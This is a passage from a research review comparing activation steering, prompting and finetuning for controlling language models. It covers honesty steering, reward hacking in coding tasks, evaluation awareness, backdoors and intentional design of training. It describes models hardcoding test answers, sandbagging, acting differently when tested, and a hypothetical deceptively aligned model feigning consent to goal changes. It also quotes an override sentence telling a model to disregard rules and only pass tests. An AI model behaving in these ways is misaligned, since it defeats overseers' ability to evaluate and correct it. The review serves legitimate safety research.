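In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) studied traits that matter more to developers than whether a model mentions a bridge. They gave two larger models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (27 billion), a malicious system prompt and tried to undo its effect by steering.

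In the honesty scenarios, the model is told about a specific mistake it made in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The system prompt ends with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. Leaving out the mistake counts as dishonest. The compassion scenarios involve users in emotional difficulty and a system prompt that makes the model dismissive. Fifty training scenarios per trait were enough to compute the vectors.

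Herbster and colleagues compared adding a fixed vector with two selective edits, which change a token's activation only if it lies on the wrong side of a boundary between the two kinds of answer. One moves these activations to a typical honest value. The other reflects them across the boundary, so those farthest from it move the most. On Llama, all three methods counteracted the malicious prompt. At the best layers, honesty scored about 62 to 77 out of 100, compassion 71 to 78, and coherence 87 to 95.

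The methods differed in their side effects. The fixed vector lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, even at the strength the researchers had selected as best. It also made the model repeat itself more than the other methods did in long conversations. Reflection preserved general ability best. The edit that moves activations to a typical honest value did almost as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, the activations for neutral requests lay near or below the boundary, so the edit changed text that wasn't dishonest.

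The honesty vector also worked in situations quite unlike its training data. On MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie, the two selective edits raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%. Finetuning on risky financial advice had made another copy of Llama broadly misaligned. The same edits raised that copy's score from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, although the researchers had computed the vector on the original model. In AuditBench, an investigator tries to uncover behaviours that finetuned models hide. With steering, the investigator found 80 to 90% of them, compared with about 40% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool.

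The Among Us result is harder to interpret. In this game, impostors must deceive their crewmates, and steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% or 80%, depending on the edit. Crewmates should win more often if steering makes the impostors honest, but also if it makes them worse at the game, so the win rate can't distinguish between these effects.

Herbster and colleagues attribute the poor results in AxBench largely to the training data and the choice of layer. That may be part of the reason, but they didn't test it. They compared the steered model with the unsteered one under good and bad system prompts, but did not finetune a model on the same 50 scenarios or add a second prompt to counter the malicious one. Their comparison with finetuning relies on another group's results.

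### Exact instructions and tool use

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested simpler edits on a wider range of practical tasks. They used three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and five or six kinds of edit, mostly fixed directions. In the first task, the model had to obey a constraint on form, such as writing only in lowercase or ending with the sentence "Hope this helps!" They computed each vector from questions with and without the instruction, then applied it to new questions that did not mention the constraint.

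The tool-use tasks test whether a model calls a tool when it can, asks for missing information, and declines if no suitable tool exists. A follow-up succeeds only if the model first makes the right decision and then calls the tool correctly once it has what it needs. The table gives success rates in percent and shows the best edit for each entry:

| Task | Model | Unchanged | Prompting | Best edit |
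|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on form | Qwen3 8B | 3.2 | 95.6 | 39.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 90.9 | 28.0 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.5 | 89.9 | 34.0 |
| Tool use, follow-up | Qwen3 8B | 13.0 | 24.5 | 18.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 20.5 | 45.3 | 26.5 |
| Tool use, long conversations | Qwen3 8B | 8.3 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
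| Mathematics | Qwen3 8B | 81.4 | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 50.4 | 47.9 | 51.1 |

Prompting easily beat activation edits on the constraints. No edit produced the required final sentence on any model, as one would expect, since a constant push cannot apply only at the end of an answer.

Steering's advantages are small. In long conversations with tools, the best edit for Gemma succeeded in seven of 600 conversations, and the prompt succeeded in six. In mathematics, the gain on the same model was two problems out of 280. Choosing the best of several edits after seeing the results also makes steering look better than it is. An edit that helped on one set of mathematics problems often did not help on another.

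One kind of edit also beat prompting at judging whether an agent's next action was safe, by 1.4 points on Qwen and 2.3 on Gemma. But its accuracy was only 48% on Qwen and 51% on Gemma, and random guessing would get about 50%.

When Cai and colleagues tried to shorten Llama's reasoning, the strongest steering edit cut its length by 23% but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt cut the length by 30% and left accuracy at 47.2%. The benchmark includes no finetuned models or newer edits that adjust to each token, so its results apply mainly to simple vectors.

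Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did include finetuning in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They altered the results of web searches and calculations and counted how often agents passed the errors on to users. Asking six models to verify conflicting results lowered this rate from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations and from 75.4% to 70.0% for searches, without reducing accuracy when the tools were right. Finetuning did less than prompting. On searches, preference optimisation lowered the rate by 1.1 to 4.7 points on three models, but somewhat reduced accuracy. Reinforcement learning helped one model and slightly worsened the other two.

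The same three models already had information they could have used, since a probe on their activations after a calculation separated correct from altered results almost perfectly. Steering along the difference in activations between the two generally made the models adopt fewer errors, but only one clearly became more accurate. At the highest strength, all three made more mistakes even when the results were correct.

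### Reward hacking in long coding tasks

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested steering in a setting closer to the problem of unintended motives. They gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. The model can pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into its code, so an honest model submits a proper solution and fails the tests. Each attempt could run to 120 turns and take hours. They also used the original tasks, with correct tests, to check the model's ability.

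They compared three main approaches. One was a prompt containing a list of rules against reward hacking. Another was a mean-difference vector, computed from moments in 24 earlier runs when the model decided to cheat or declined to. The third was a vector found by gradient descent, which made 108 cheating sentences from the model's reasoning less likely and stock sentences about submitting honestly more likely. Meek and colleagues either added a vector at every reasoning token or capped the activation, meaning that they changed it only when it went past a threshold in the direction of cheating. These are some of the results:

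| Change | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Mean difference, added | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Mean difference, capped | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Optimised vector, added | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, capped | 0% | 75% | 65% |

Steering and the prompt both nearly eliminated cheating. Each row covers 60 attempts, so the difference between 2% and 0% is a single attempt. The best vector has a larger lead in honest submissions, 55 against 47, but it was the best of 20 steering settings. Its apparent gain in ability, from 45 solved tasks to 49, could easily be due to chance. Capping the optimised vector seems to have reduced the model's ability.

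The optimised vector, which was learned from outputs, and the mean difference, which was computed from activations, both stopped the cheating. On this test, using activations had no clear advantage over using outputs.

Meek and colleagues argue that steering is more robust than a prompt. When they added a sentence telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that it should disregard rules to the contrary, most of the prompt's benefit disappeared. This shows that the prompt is fragile, but they did not report giving the same sentence to a steered model, so their claim that steering is more robust is still a conjecture.

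Their vectors also reduced reward hacking on ordinary written tasks. On 309 new prompts, the unsteered model hacked 42% of the time and gave 4% broken answers. Adding the mean-difference vector lowered the hacking rate to 28%, with hardly any broken answers. A vector optimised with sentences better suited to these tasks lowered it to 12% with 6% broken answers, or to 6% with 11% broken. The researchers needed 91 examples from the new tasks to choose the strengths. They did not test the prompt on these tasks or compare any of these results with finetuning.

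### When activation edits have done better

The case for activation edits is strongest when developers don't control everything the model reads, because a user can contradict an instruction but can't delete a steering vector. Wu and colleagues found that edits meant to keep a model off a topic withstood attacks that defeated prompting, and Herbster and colleagues steered successfully against a hostile system prompt. But users can't change finetuned weights either, so this is a stronger reason to avoid relying on prompts than to edit activations.

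Edits have also done better with broad traits than with specific content. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduced a kind of edit that beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models, but prompting still did better on AxBench. If developers can state exactly what they want and the model follows instructions, a prompt is usually the better choice. A trait such as honesty is harder to specify in a sentence, and it may correspond more closely to a direction in the model's activations.

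In Yang, Jiang and colleagues' comparison, learned edits tended to give more control and do less damage than vectors computed without training. Selective edits can also preserve the model's abilities better than adding the same vector every time, as they did for Herbster and colleagues, provided that ordinary text falls on the side of the boundary where the edit doesn't act.

Steering has not yet met Greenblatt's standard. It can work with few examples, but finetuning might too, and the studies in which steering needed only 50 scenarios or 24 runs did not include finetuning. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that methods differ greatly in how much of their full effect they keep with less training data. But they compared each method with its own best result, so a weak method can look efficient. They also tested generalisation by switching from English to four other languages. The steering effect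 often remained, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

None of these studies compared a good activation edit with well-run reinforcement learning on the same task. The study of faulty tools came closest, but it tested reinforcement learning on web searches and steering on calculations.

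## Whether a steering direction carries the intended concept

An activation edit can make a model's answers look more honest while acting partly on something other than honesty. A steering vector computed as a mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, but developers name it after the one difference they had in mind. If another difference produces part of the effect, the edit gives the right output for the wrong reason, as finetuning can.

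In the earlier worked example, the differences (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 2) averaged to the vector v = (2, 0, 1). Suppose the first coordinate encodes honesty and the third formality. In the second pair, the honest answer was also more formal, so steering with v makes the model more formal as well as more honest. An honesty test can miss this if the judge mistakes formality for honesty because formal answers sound trustworthy. If the judge gives one point per unit of each, adding v raises the score by 3 points, 2 for honesty and 1 for formality.

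Developers could remove the third component by rewriting the dishonest answer in the second pair to be as formal as the honest one. Both differences and their mean would then be (2, 0, 0). They could instead add a third pair whose dishonest answer is more formal, with a difference of (2, 0, −2), so that formality cancels in the average. If they know which direction encodes formality, they could also subtract that component from v. All three fixes require someone to suspect first that formality is affecting v.

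Real pairs seldom match this well. Herbster and colleagues used honest and dishonest system prompts that differed only in the closing instruction. But they recorded activations over the model's responses, and an admission may differ from a deflection in length and tone as well as honesty.

Subtracting a known component from a steering direction is not always enough, either. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. One method finds one direction for these false refusals and one for justified refusals, subtracts from the first whatever it shares with the second, and removes the resulting direction from the model's activations. The table gives safety scores, where 1 is best. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.

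| Model | Harmful requests, before | After steering | With a jailbreak, before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The steered models were about as safe as before on plain harmful requests, so they would have passed an ordinary safety check, but jailbreaks worked better on all four. Perhaps whatever causes false refusals also helps a model resist disguised requests. Goyal and Daumé argue that developers should check whether an edit preserves general abilities, whether it preserves closely related behaviour, and whether that behaviour holds up under attack. None of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed included the last check.

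### Predicting a property and using it

A probe can predict a property from part of an activation that the model never uses. Suppose that, in the later layers, whether the model answers honestly depends only on the first coordinate, and the third coordinate equals the first on every input that researchers try. A probe that reads only the third coordinate will predict honesty perfectly, but adding 5 to that coordinate won't affect whether the model answers honestly. Researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by changing the activation along it, because this affects the output only if the later layers respond to that direction.

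Research on models' awareness of being tested shows that activations can support accurate prediction without giving equally good control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear boundary separated tests from ordinary use in the activations of all six open models it examined, at least at some layers, but interventions on those activations gave only partial control. *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* examines whether such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B causes sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). On new prompts, the direction distinguished tests from ordinary use fairly well, ranking a random test above a random example of ordinary use about 81% of the time, but, as the title indicates, it did not detect the sabotage.

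In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in a probe for detecting backdoored models. Across 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering with this direction worked no better than steering in random directions. Anthropic's probe had succeeded on different models, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a direction that detects a behaviour well may not control it.

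Adding a vector can produce activations that the model would never produce on its own, so removing a direction is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it. *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points to evidence that models can sometimes detect when someone is steering them, and could infer from this that they are being tested.

Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction carries the intended concept. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes steering gpt-oss-20b with sparse-autoencoder features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy. Both sets raised the model's test awareness by similar amounts. Someone who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that test awareness was a sign of scheming.

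*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with these properties, so they don't show that mean differences often behave this way. Hewitt replies that mean differences are no more natural than these vectors. At the least, testing a direction at one strength provides little evidence about what it does at another.

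The choice of test also matters. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same edits at the same strength while four models either answered questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled what the models reported and what they did. A vector that changes how a model describes itself may therefore barely change how it acts.

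### Side effects on other safety tests

If a vector carries more than the intended concept, steering with it should change other behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested this on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five steering methods to suppress refusals, reduce hallucinations or reduce bias, then measured the effect on all the other behaviours in a set of 18 datasets. With scores between 0 and 1, their two measures are

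effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

entanglement = √[ average of (steered score − original score)² ]

The average for effectiveness covers the tests of the steered behaviour, and the average for entanglement covers all other tests. Raising a target score from 0.8 to 0.9 gives an effectiveness of 0.5, because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. If four other scores change by 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, entanglement is about 0.07. Improvements count as entanglement too, because the formula squares the changes.

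Reasoning was hardly affected, with entanglement below 2% throughout. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were affected most, with losses of up to 76%. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%, though the effect on Qwen was negligible. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text shifted Gemma's political leaning to the left and Llama's to the right.

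Vectors with the same label could also have different side effects. Siu and colleagues used two methods to reduce invented facts in Llama's output. The method based on a principal component also reduced contradictions with the supplied text, while contrastive activation addition increased them. The methods also differed in which tokens they changed, so the vectors may not fully explain the difference in side effects.

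The refusal results concern removing a safety behaviour, and Siu and colleagues warn against using them to judge steering for good purposes. Applying an edit only when the prompt resembled the target cases often reduced entanglement but never eliminated it. This worked poorly in the bias tests because the prompts looked too much like ordinary ones.

Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, but stress that they have not tested it. Suppose a model represents honesty along (1, 0, 0) but detects formality by taking an activation's dot product with (0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding the honesty vector (2, 0, 0) then raises the formality signal by 1.2, even if the contrast pairs used to find the vector match perfectly in style. Badly matched pairs could produce the same side effect. Two behaviours may also be genuinely related. A more honest model ought to flatter people less, so a drop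 in sycophancy would be a reason to trust an honesty vector.

Steering can have side effects unrelated to the intended concept. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that even a vector meant to shorten answers made attacks on Qwen2.5 7B succeed more often. A corrected version of the vector kept the intended effect.

### Collateral damage by direction

One could try to reduce side effects without knowing what they are, by avoiding changes in directions that the model uses heavily. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from changing an activation h to x as

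damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Ideally, Σ would record how all the model's other features are arranged, and the formula would give the average squared change along them. Nobody has a full list of these features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. The formula then gives more weight to changes in directions where those activations are usually large. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed and looks for the x that minimizes the formula, given a chosen cosine to the steering vector.

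In a simplified version of the honesty example that ignores the fixed length, suppose the change must have a product of 5 with v = (2, 0, 1). These are the cheapest changes:

| Cost per squared unit | Cheapest change |
|---|---|
| Honesty 1, formality 1 | (2, 0, 1) |
| Honesty 1, formality 4 | (2.35, 0, 0.29) |
| Honesty 4, formality 1 | (1.25, 0, 2.5) |

The method removes most of the unwanted component if changing formality damages the model more than changing honesty does, but if changing honesty does more damage, the method meets the target mainly by making the model more formal. So minimising damage can't repair a badly chosen vector, and may make the problem worse.

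Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests and measuring their accuracy on ordinary tasks. At the same rate of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than those steered with activation addition. But a simpler method, Slerp, did nearly as well. It rotates the activation towards the vector without changing its length, and gives all directions equal weight. COAST's average compliance differed from Slerp's by −0.7 to +2.1 percentage points, and its accuracy by −0.25 to +0.33 points. Most of the gain over activation addition therefore seems to come from preserving length rather than from weighting each direction separately.

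They also found that accuracy fell as their damage measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks. But the comparison covered only one model, steered at many strengths. Stronger steering increases the damage and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with strength would show a similar correlation.

### Steering against awareness of tests

Safety researchers sometimes steer a model away from the belief that it is being tested, to see how it would behave in real use. This only works if the steering vector represents that belief and little else. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* gives a reason to doubt that vectors are this specific. It describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B built from the contrast between "a script will verify your answer" and "a human will evaluate your answer". Steering towards the script made the model more Machiavellian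 and more inclined to violent actions, while steering towards the human had the opposite effect.

Either half of the contrast could have caused the misalignment. In a reply to a reader, the researchers said they had also computed a vector by contrasting prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that did not mention grading. Steering away from the human grader with this vector did not cause such misalignment, so the mention of a script probably matters.

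"Not a test" can also mean several things. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that outputs a marker when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model in a system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The two statements aren't equivalent, because someone can evaluate a deployed model. A vector based on tests and deployment may therefore miss part of what researchers want to remove.

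A model that believes it is being tested may think the user is testing its ability to follow instructions or testing its boundaries. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) distinguish these beliefs in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. With Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model thought its ability was being tested. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with one of these thoughts, compliance shifted as predicted for 10 of 11 openings. Two vectors could therefore suppress test awareness by the same amount and have quite different effects on safety.

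This makes the results of such steering hard to interpret. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks that used real data twice as often when it was steered to be less aware of testing. Some other models complied more when they were steered to be more aware. The Qwen3 result might show how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, or the vector might have weakened its caution directly.

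### The donut shop and the pretending model

What a contrast captures also depends on the model's motives. In 2023 Turner compared steering to a change of mood. A hungry person has learned to always turn towards the donut shop at a certain junction, so rewarding that choice again teaches them nothing new. The smell near the shop makes them want donuts more, and walking to the train station makes them want donuts less. Adding the difference between those two moods elsewhere would make them want donuts more in general. Turner thought steering vectors might work like this, changing how a model uses its existing machinery without rewiring it, though he called this explanation "possibly wrong".

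Turner offered the analogy in reply to a harder case from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. Kokotajlo imagined a deceptively aligned model that is asked whether developers may change its goals. It chooses (A), meaning yes, because refusing would reveal its deception. Finetuning it to choose (A) strengthens the pretence. A steering vector is instead computed by comparing the model's activations after (A) with those after (B), the refusal, and after (B) the model might be in the same state as if it had stopped pretending.

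Suppose one coordinate encodes willingness to be changed and another encodes pretence:

| Model | After (A) | After (B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Pretending | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Developers would call each difference a willingness vector, and adding either could make (A) more likely. But in the pretending model, the vector represents only pretence, so adding it would strengthen the deception. Subtracting it might make the model reveal its goals, as Kokotajlo hoped.

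Kokotajlo asked whether one could learn the same thing by writing (B) into the prompt and letting the model continue. One might not, because a capable model might notice that someone else wrote the (B), while a change to its activations could incline it to choose (B) by itself. But the model might also treat (B) as a mistake or as part of another deception, in which case the vector would capture that instead. In *Ghost Hunt*, a direction built from a backdoor's trigger worked better than the one built from general questions, but a user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger.

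### Honesty without approved answers

Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, argues against judging a model's honesty by whether evaluators approve of its outputs. If a model becomes more capable than its evaluators, appearing honest may be an easier way to win their approval than being honest. Clark therefore wants a training signal that comes from the model's activations, needs no labels for preferred answers, and carries over to situations unlike those in training.

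The method uses 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model it is honest or dishonest. Each prompt stops before the model answers, so the activations can't reflect differences between finished answers. Clark then trains small changes to the weights, controlled by a setting that runs from −1 to +1. The main loss rewards changes that move the activations in opposite directions along the honest–dishonest axis at −1 and +1. Other loss terms keep the text fluent and make the model's preferences shift in opposite directions at those two values.

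The loss therefore measures a kind of internal consistency. It doesn't determine which end of the steering direction is the honest one, so Clark finds out afterwards with a small validation set. This step relies on human judgement of the model's behaviour, though much less than ordinary finetuning does.

The test used 1,360 moral dilemmas, in which honesty often conflicts with values such as loyalty or self-interest. Clark added 40 control questions that honesty steering should not affect, about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences such as a favourite colour. These are the results for Gemma 3 1B:

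| Method | Honesty answers changed | Changed the wrong way | Control answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Simple prompt | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Activation addition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AntiPaSTO changed three times as many honesty answers as the simple prompt, and few of them in the wrong direction. On Clark's overall score, which also penalises unwanted changes, AntiPaSTO got 31.2, a prompt written by a language model got 13.0, and the simple prompt got 4.5. The transfer is notable because the training pairs contained no moral dilemmas. AntiPaSTO was less reliable on larger models, some of which needed a search over settings. Even with that search, Llama 3.1 8B remained hard to steer.

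The last column shows that the method changed nearly half of the answers that should have stayed the same, which is a serious problem for the claim that it controls honesty. In another model, Olmo 3 7B, moving the steering setting from one extreme to the other shifted the log-odds of honesty answers by 0.8, arithmetic answers by 1.0 and arbitrary preferences by 1.6. Some of these changes could still reflect honesty, since a model told to be dishonest might get arithmetic wrong on purpose, but a change in favourite colour is harder to explain that way.

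Removing approved answers from the loss also doesn't solve Kokotajlo's case. If a model is pretending to be aligned, telling it that it is honest or dishonest may change only the character it plays. Its activations could then move consistently along the honesty axis without any change in its own goals or its willingness to lie for them.

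## Using internal representations to choose what finetuning teaches

Developers usually edit a model's activations after training. They could also use what they know about its internal representations during finetuning, so that the model learns only what they want it to from each example. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, sets out a programme for doing this in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* and calls the approach intentional design.

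Its main example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Finetuning on many such texts would make a model better at arithmetic, but it would also make the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire computes the gradient at each token's activation and compares it with the directions of sparse-autoencoder features:

effect on feature f = average over tokens of z_f · ( g · d_f )

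Here g is the gradient, d_f is the feature's direction and z_f is how active the feature is on that token. The result is a list of labelled features that training on the text would affect. For the pirate text, the list also included encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

Someone who reads the list could ask to keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate speech. Goodfire says the obvious method, removing the pirate direction from the gradient, eventually fails because the texts still contain pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. The company says better algorithms exist but reports no result for this example. It also acknowledges that developers could solve such a toy problem without looking inside the model, for instance by preference optimisation on pairs of solutions with and without pirate speech. More broadly,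 it hopes that a language model with a written constitution could review what each example would teach and choose what to keep.

### One reward, several lessons

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how training on a single score can teach a model several things at once. It starts from the exact solution for training with a penalty for drift, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp( r(x, y) / β ) and then rescales.

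Suppose each concept i has a score cᵢ(x, y) for how clearly a response shows it, and the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · c₁(x, y)^(1/β) · c₂(x, y)^(1/β) · …

Each concept multiplies the response's probability by its own factor, whether or not the developers meant to reward it.

Take a model that is equally likely to give a plain answer or a flattering one, both correct. Correctness earns 1 point. The flattering answer earns another 0.5, perhaps because the people who compared answers enjoyed the praise. With β = 0.5, ideal training has this effect:

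| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Reward for correctness | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for flattery | 0 | 0.5 |
| exp(total reward / 0.5) | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Probability after training | 27% | 73% |

Correctness multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and cancels out, so flattery alone causes the shift. If developers subtract the flattery term, both answers have a reward of 1 and the split returns to 50/50. But developers see only the total reward, and 1.5 doesn't show where the extra half point came from, so they have to find the flattery term before they can subtract it.

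The calculation also assumes that the concepts are independent. If flattering answers also tend to be kinder, a score for flattery will partly measure kindness, and subtracting it will remove some kindness along with some flattery.

### Ways to remove a lesson

Bhalla and colleagues use this account to explain four kinds of intervention, versions of which other researchers had already proposed. The most direct is to correct the reward:

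r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

The score s measures the unwanted concept and can come from a probe, a sparse-autoencoder feature or a steering vector. If s is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, λ = 0.5 restores the even split. With λ = 1, the flattering answer's reward falls to 0.5 and its share to 27%. So a correction can push against a trait that the data reward, or strengthen a trait if λ is negative.

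Data filtering removes examples, or single tokens within them, where flattery explains the preference, and it doesn't change the reward. This can stop the model from learning to flatter, but it can't train the model to avoid flattery.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "Flatter the user" to the training prompts and leaves it out when the model is in use. The instruction already makes flattering answers likely, so the model can learn to flatter when asked instead of flattering everyone. The honest-code experiment showed the same principle in reverse. Deleting a prompt that explained the model's attention to tests made special-casing more common.

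Steering during training looks backwards at first. Developers add a flattery vector to the model's activations while they finetune it on flattering answers, then take the vector away. A very small model shows how this can prevent the model from learning to flatter. Let the probability of a flattering answer be σ(w + m), where w is a weight that training can change and m is a fixed push from the vector. If every training answer is flattering, the gradient raises w in proportion to 1 − σ(w + m). Starting from w = 0, this gives:

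| Push from the vector (m) | Probability of flattery at the start | Size of the gradient on w |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 0.50 |
| Towards flattery (4) | 98% | 0.02 |
| Away from flattery (−4) | 2% | 0.98 |

When the vector pushes towards flattery, the model already fits the training answers and the gradient is about 28 times smaller. Unless training is very long, w barely changes, and the model flatters little more than before once the vector is removed. When the vector pushes against flattery, w has to grow until it outweighs the push, so once the vector is removed, the model flatters more than it would after ordinary finetuning. Developers can therefore make a model learn a trait more strongly by steering against that trait during training. Goodfire's advice not to fight backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, is based on the same idea.

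When training penalizes drift, how well the vector protects the model depends on what the penalty compares the model with. Suppose it is the unsteered starting model. In the earlier example, a vector that raises the flattering answer's share to 73% from the start leaves the weights nothing to learn, and the share returns to 50% when the vector is removed. But if the penalty uses a steered copy of the starting model, the ideal share during training is 88%, and removing the vector lowers it only to 73%.

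If the flattery vector also contains some kindness, the model will learn less kindness from the data too.

### Planted traits and real preference data

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four interventions on traits they had deliberately taught a model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, an open dataset made for the Olmo 3 models, first by supervised finetuning and then by DPO. In both stages they altered the data for 5% of the prompts to teach a trait such as overconfidence, formality or a habit of mentioning goblins. This was enough to teach every trait they tried. Goblins, for example, came up in half of the responses to one set of test questions. The interventions generally reduced the traits substantially, but filtering out single tokens worked less well for broad traits such as formality, which are spread over a whole answer.

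With real data, developers don't know in advance what needs removing. Bhalla and colleagues ran a sparse autoencoder over Dolci's preference pairs, grouped features that tend to occur together, and looked for groups that were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They used these differences to predict how training would change each group, then trained on the data to check. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed. They accounted for only 58% when the effects were tied to particular kinds of prompt, perhaps because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

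The search found several lessons that probably nobody wanted. Some pairs in Dolci favoured answers that complied with unsafe requests, and preference training did make models refuse harmful requests less often. Other pairs favoured flattery in replies to people's speculations about physics, or links in answers on sensitive subjects. The researchers checked the links that the trained model produced and found that almost all were made up.

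Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss of refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only correcting the reward fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests while refusing few harmless ones. It also kept much of the accuracy the models gained from preference training. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from these tests.

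Steering during training did poorly at first, when it was applied to the preferred answers. The refusal vector then had less effect on the trained model, which suggests that training had changed the model in a way that bypassed the edit. Steering towards refusal worked better on the rejected answers, which had been teaching the model not to refuse.

The assumption that concepts are independent failed in other tests. When the researchers tried to remove one formatting habit, such as bold text, emoji or tables, the other habits usually changed too. Corrections based on sparse-autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the habit they targeted. The researchers also targeted four narrow behaviours they had found in Dolci, including the flattery about physics and the made-up links. All four became less common on average, but only the drop in made-up links was statistically significant.

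General sycophancy was hard to reduce for another reason. The model was already sycophantic after supervised finetuning, and preference training changed this only slightly. Correcting the reward brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before preference training, and stronger corrections (larger λ) lowered accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. DPO learns from pairs of answers, and if both answers in a pair are equally sycophantic, the correction cancels regardless of λ. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic answers in the preference data outside the physics examples. By contrast, they could make the model steadily more playful by increasing the weight on playfulness, though this lowered accuracy somewhat.

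### From inoculation prompts to inoculation adapters

Inoculation prompting had little effect on refusals in Dolci, but *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning. According to the paper, however, the prompt has to bring out the unwanted trait reliably, which it can't do if the model refuses or lacks the ability. The model may also learn to show the trait whenever it reads something that resembles the prompt.

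Their alternative replaces the prompt with a LoRA adapter:

1. Train a trait adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze the trait adapter, attach it to the model, and train a separate task adapter on data that show both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Discard the trait adapter and keep the task adapter.

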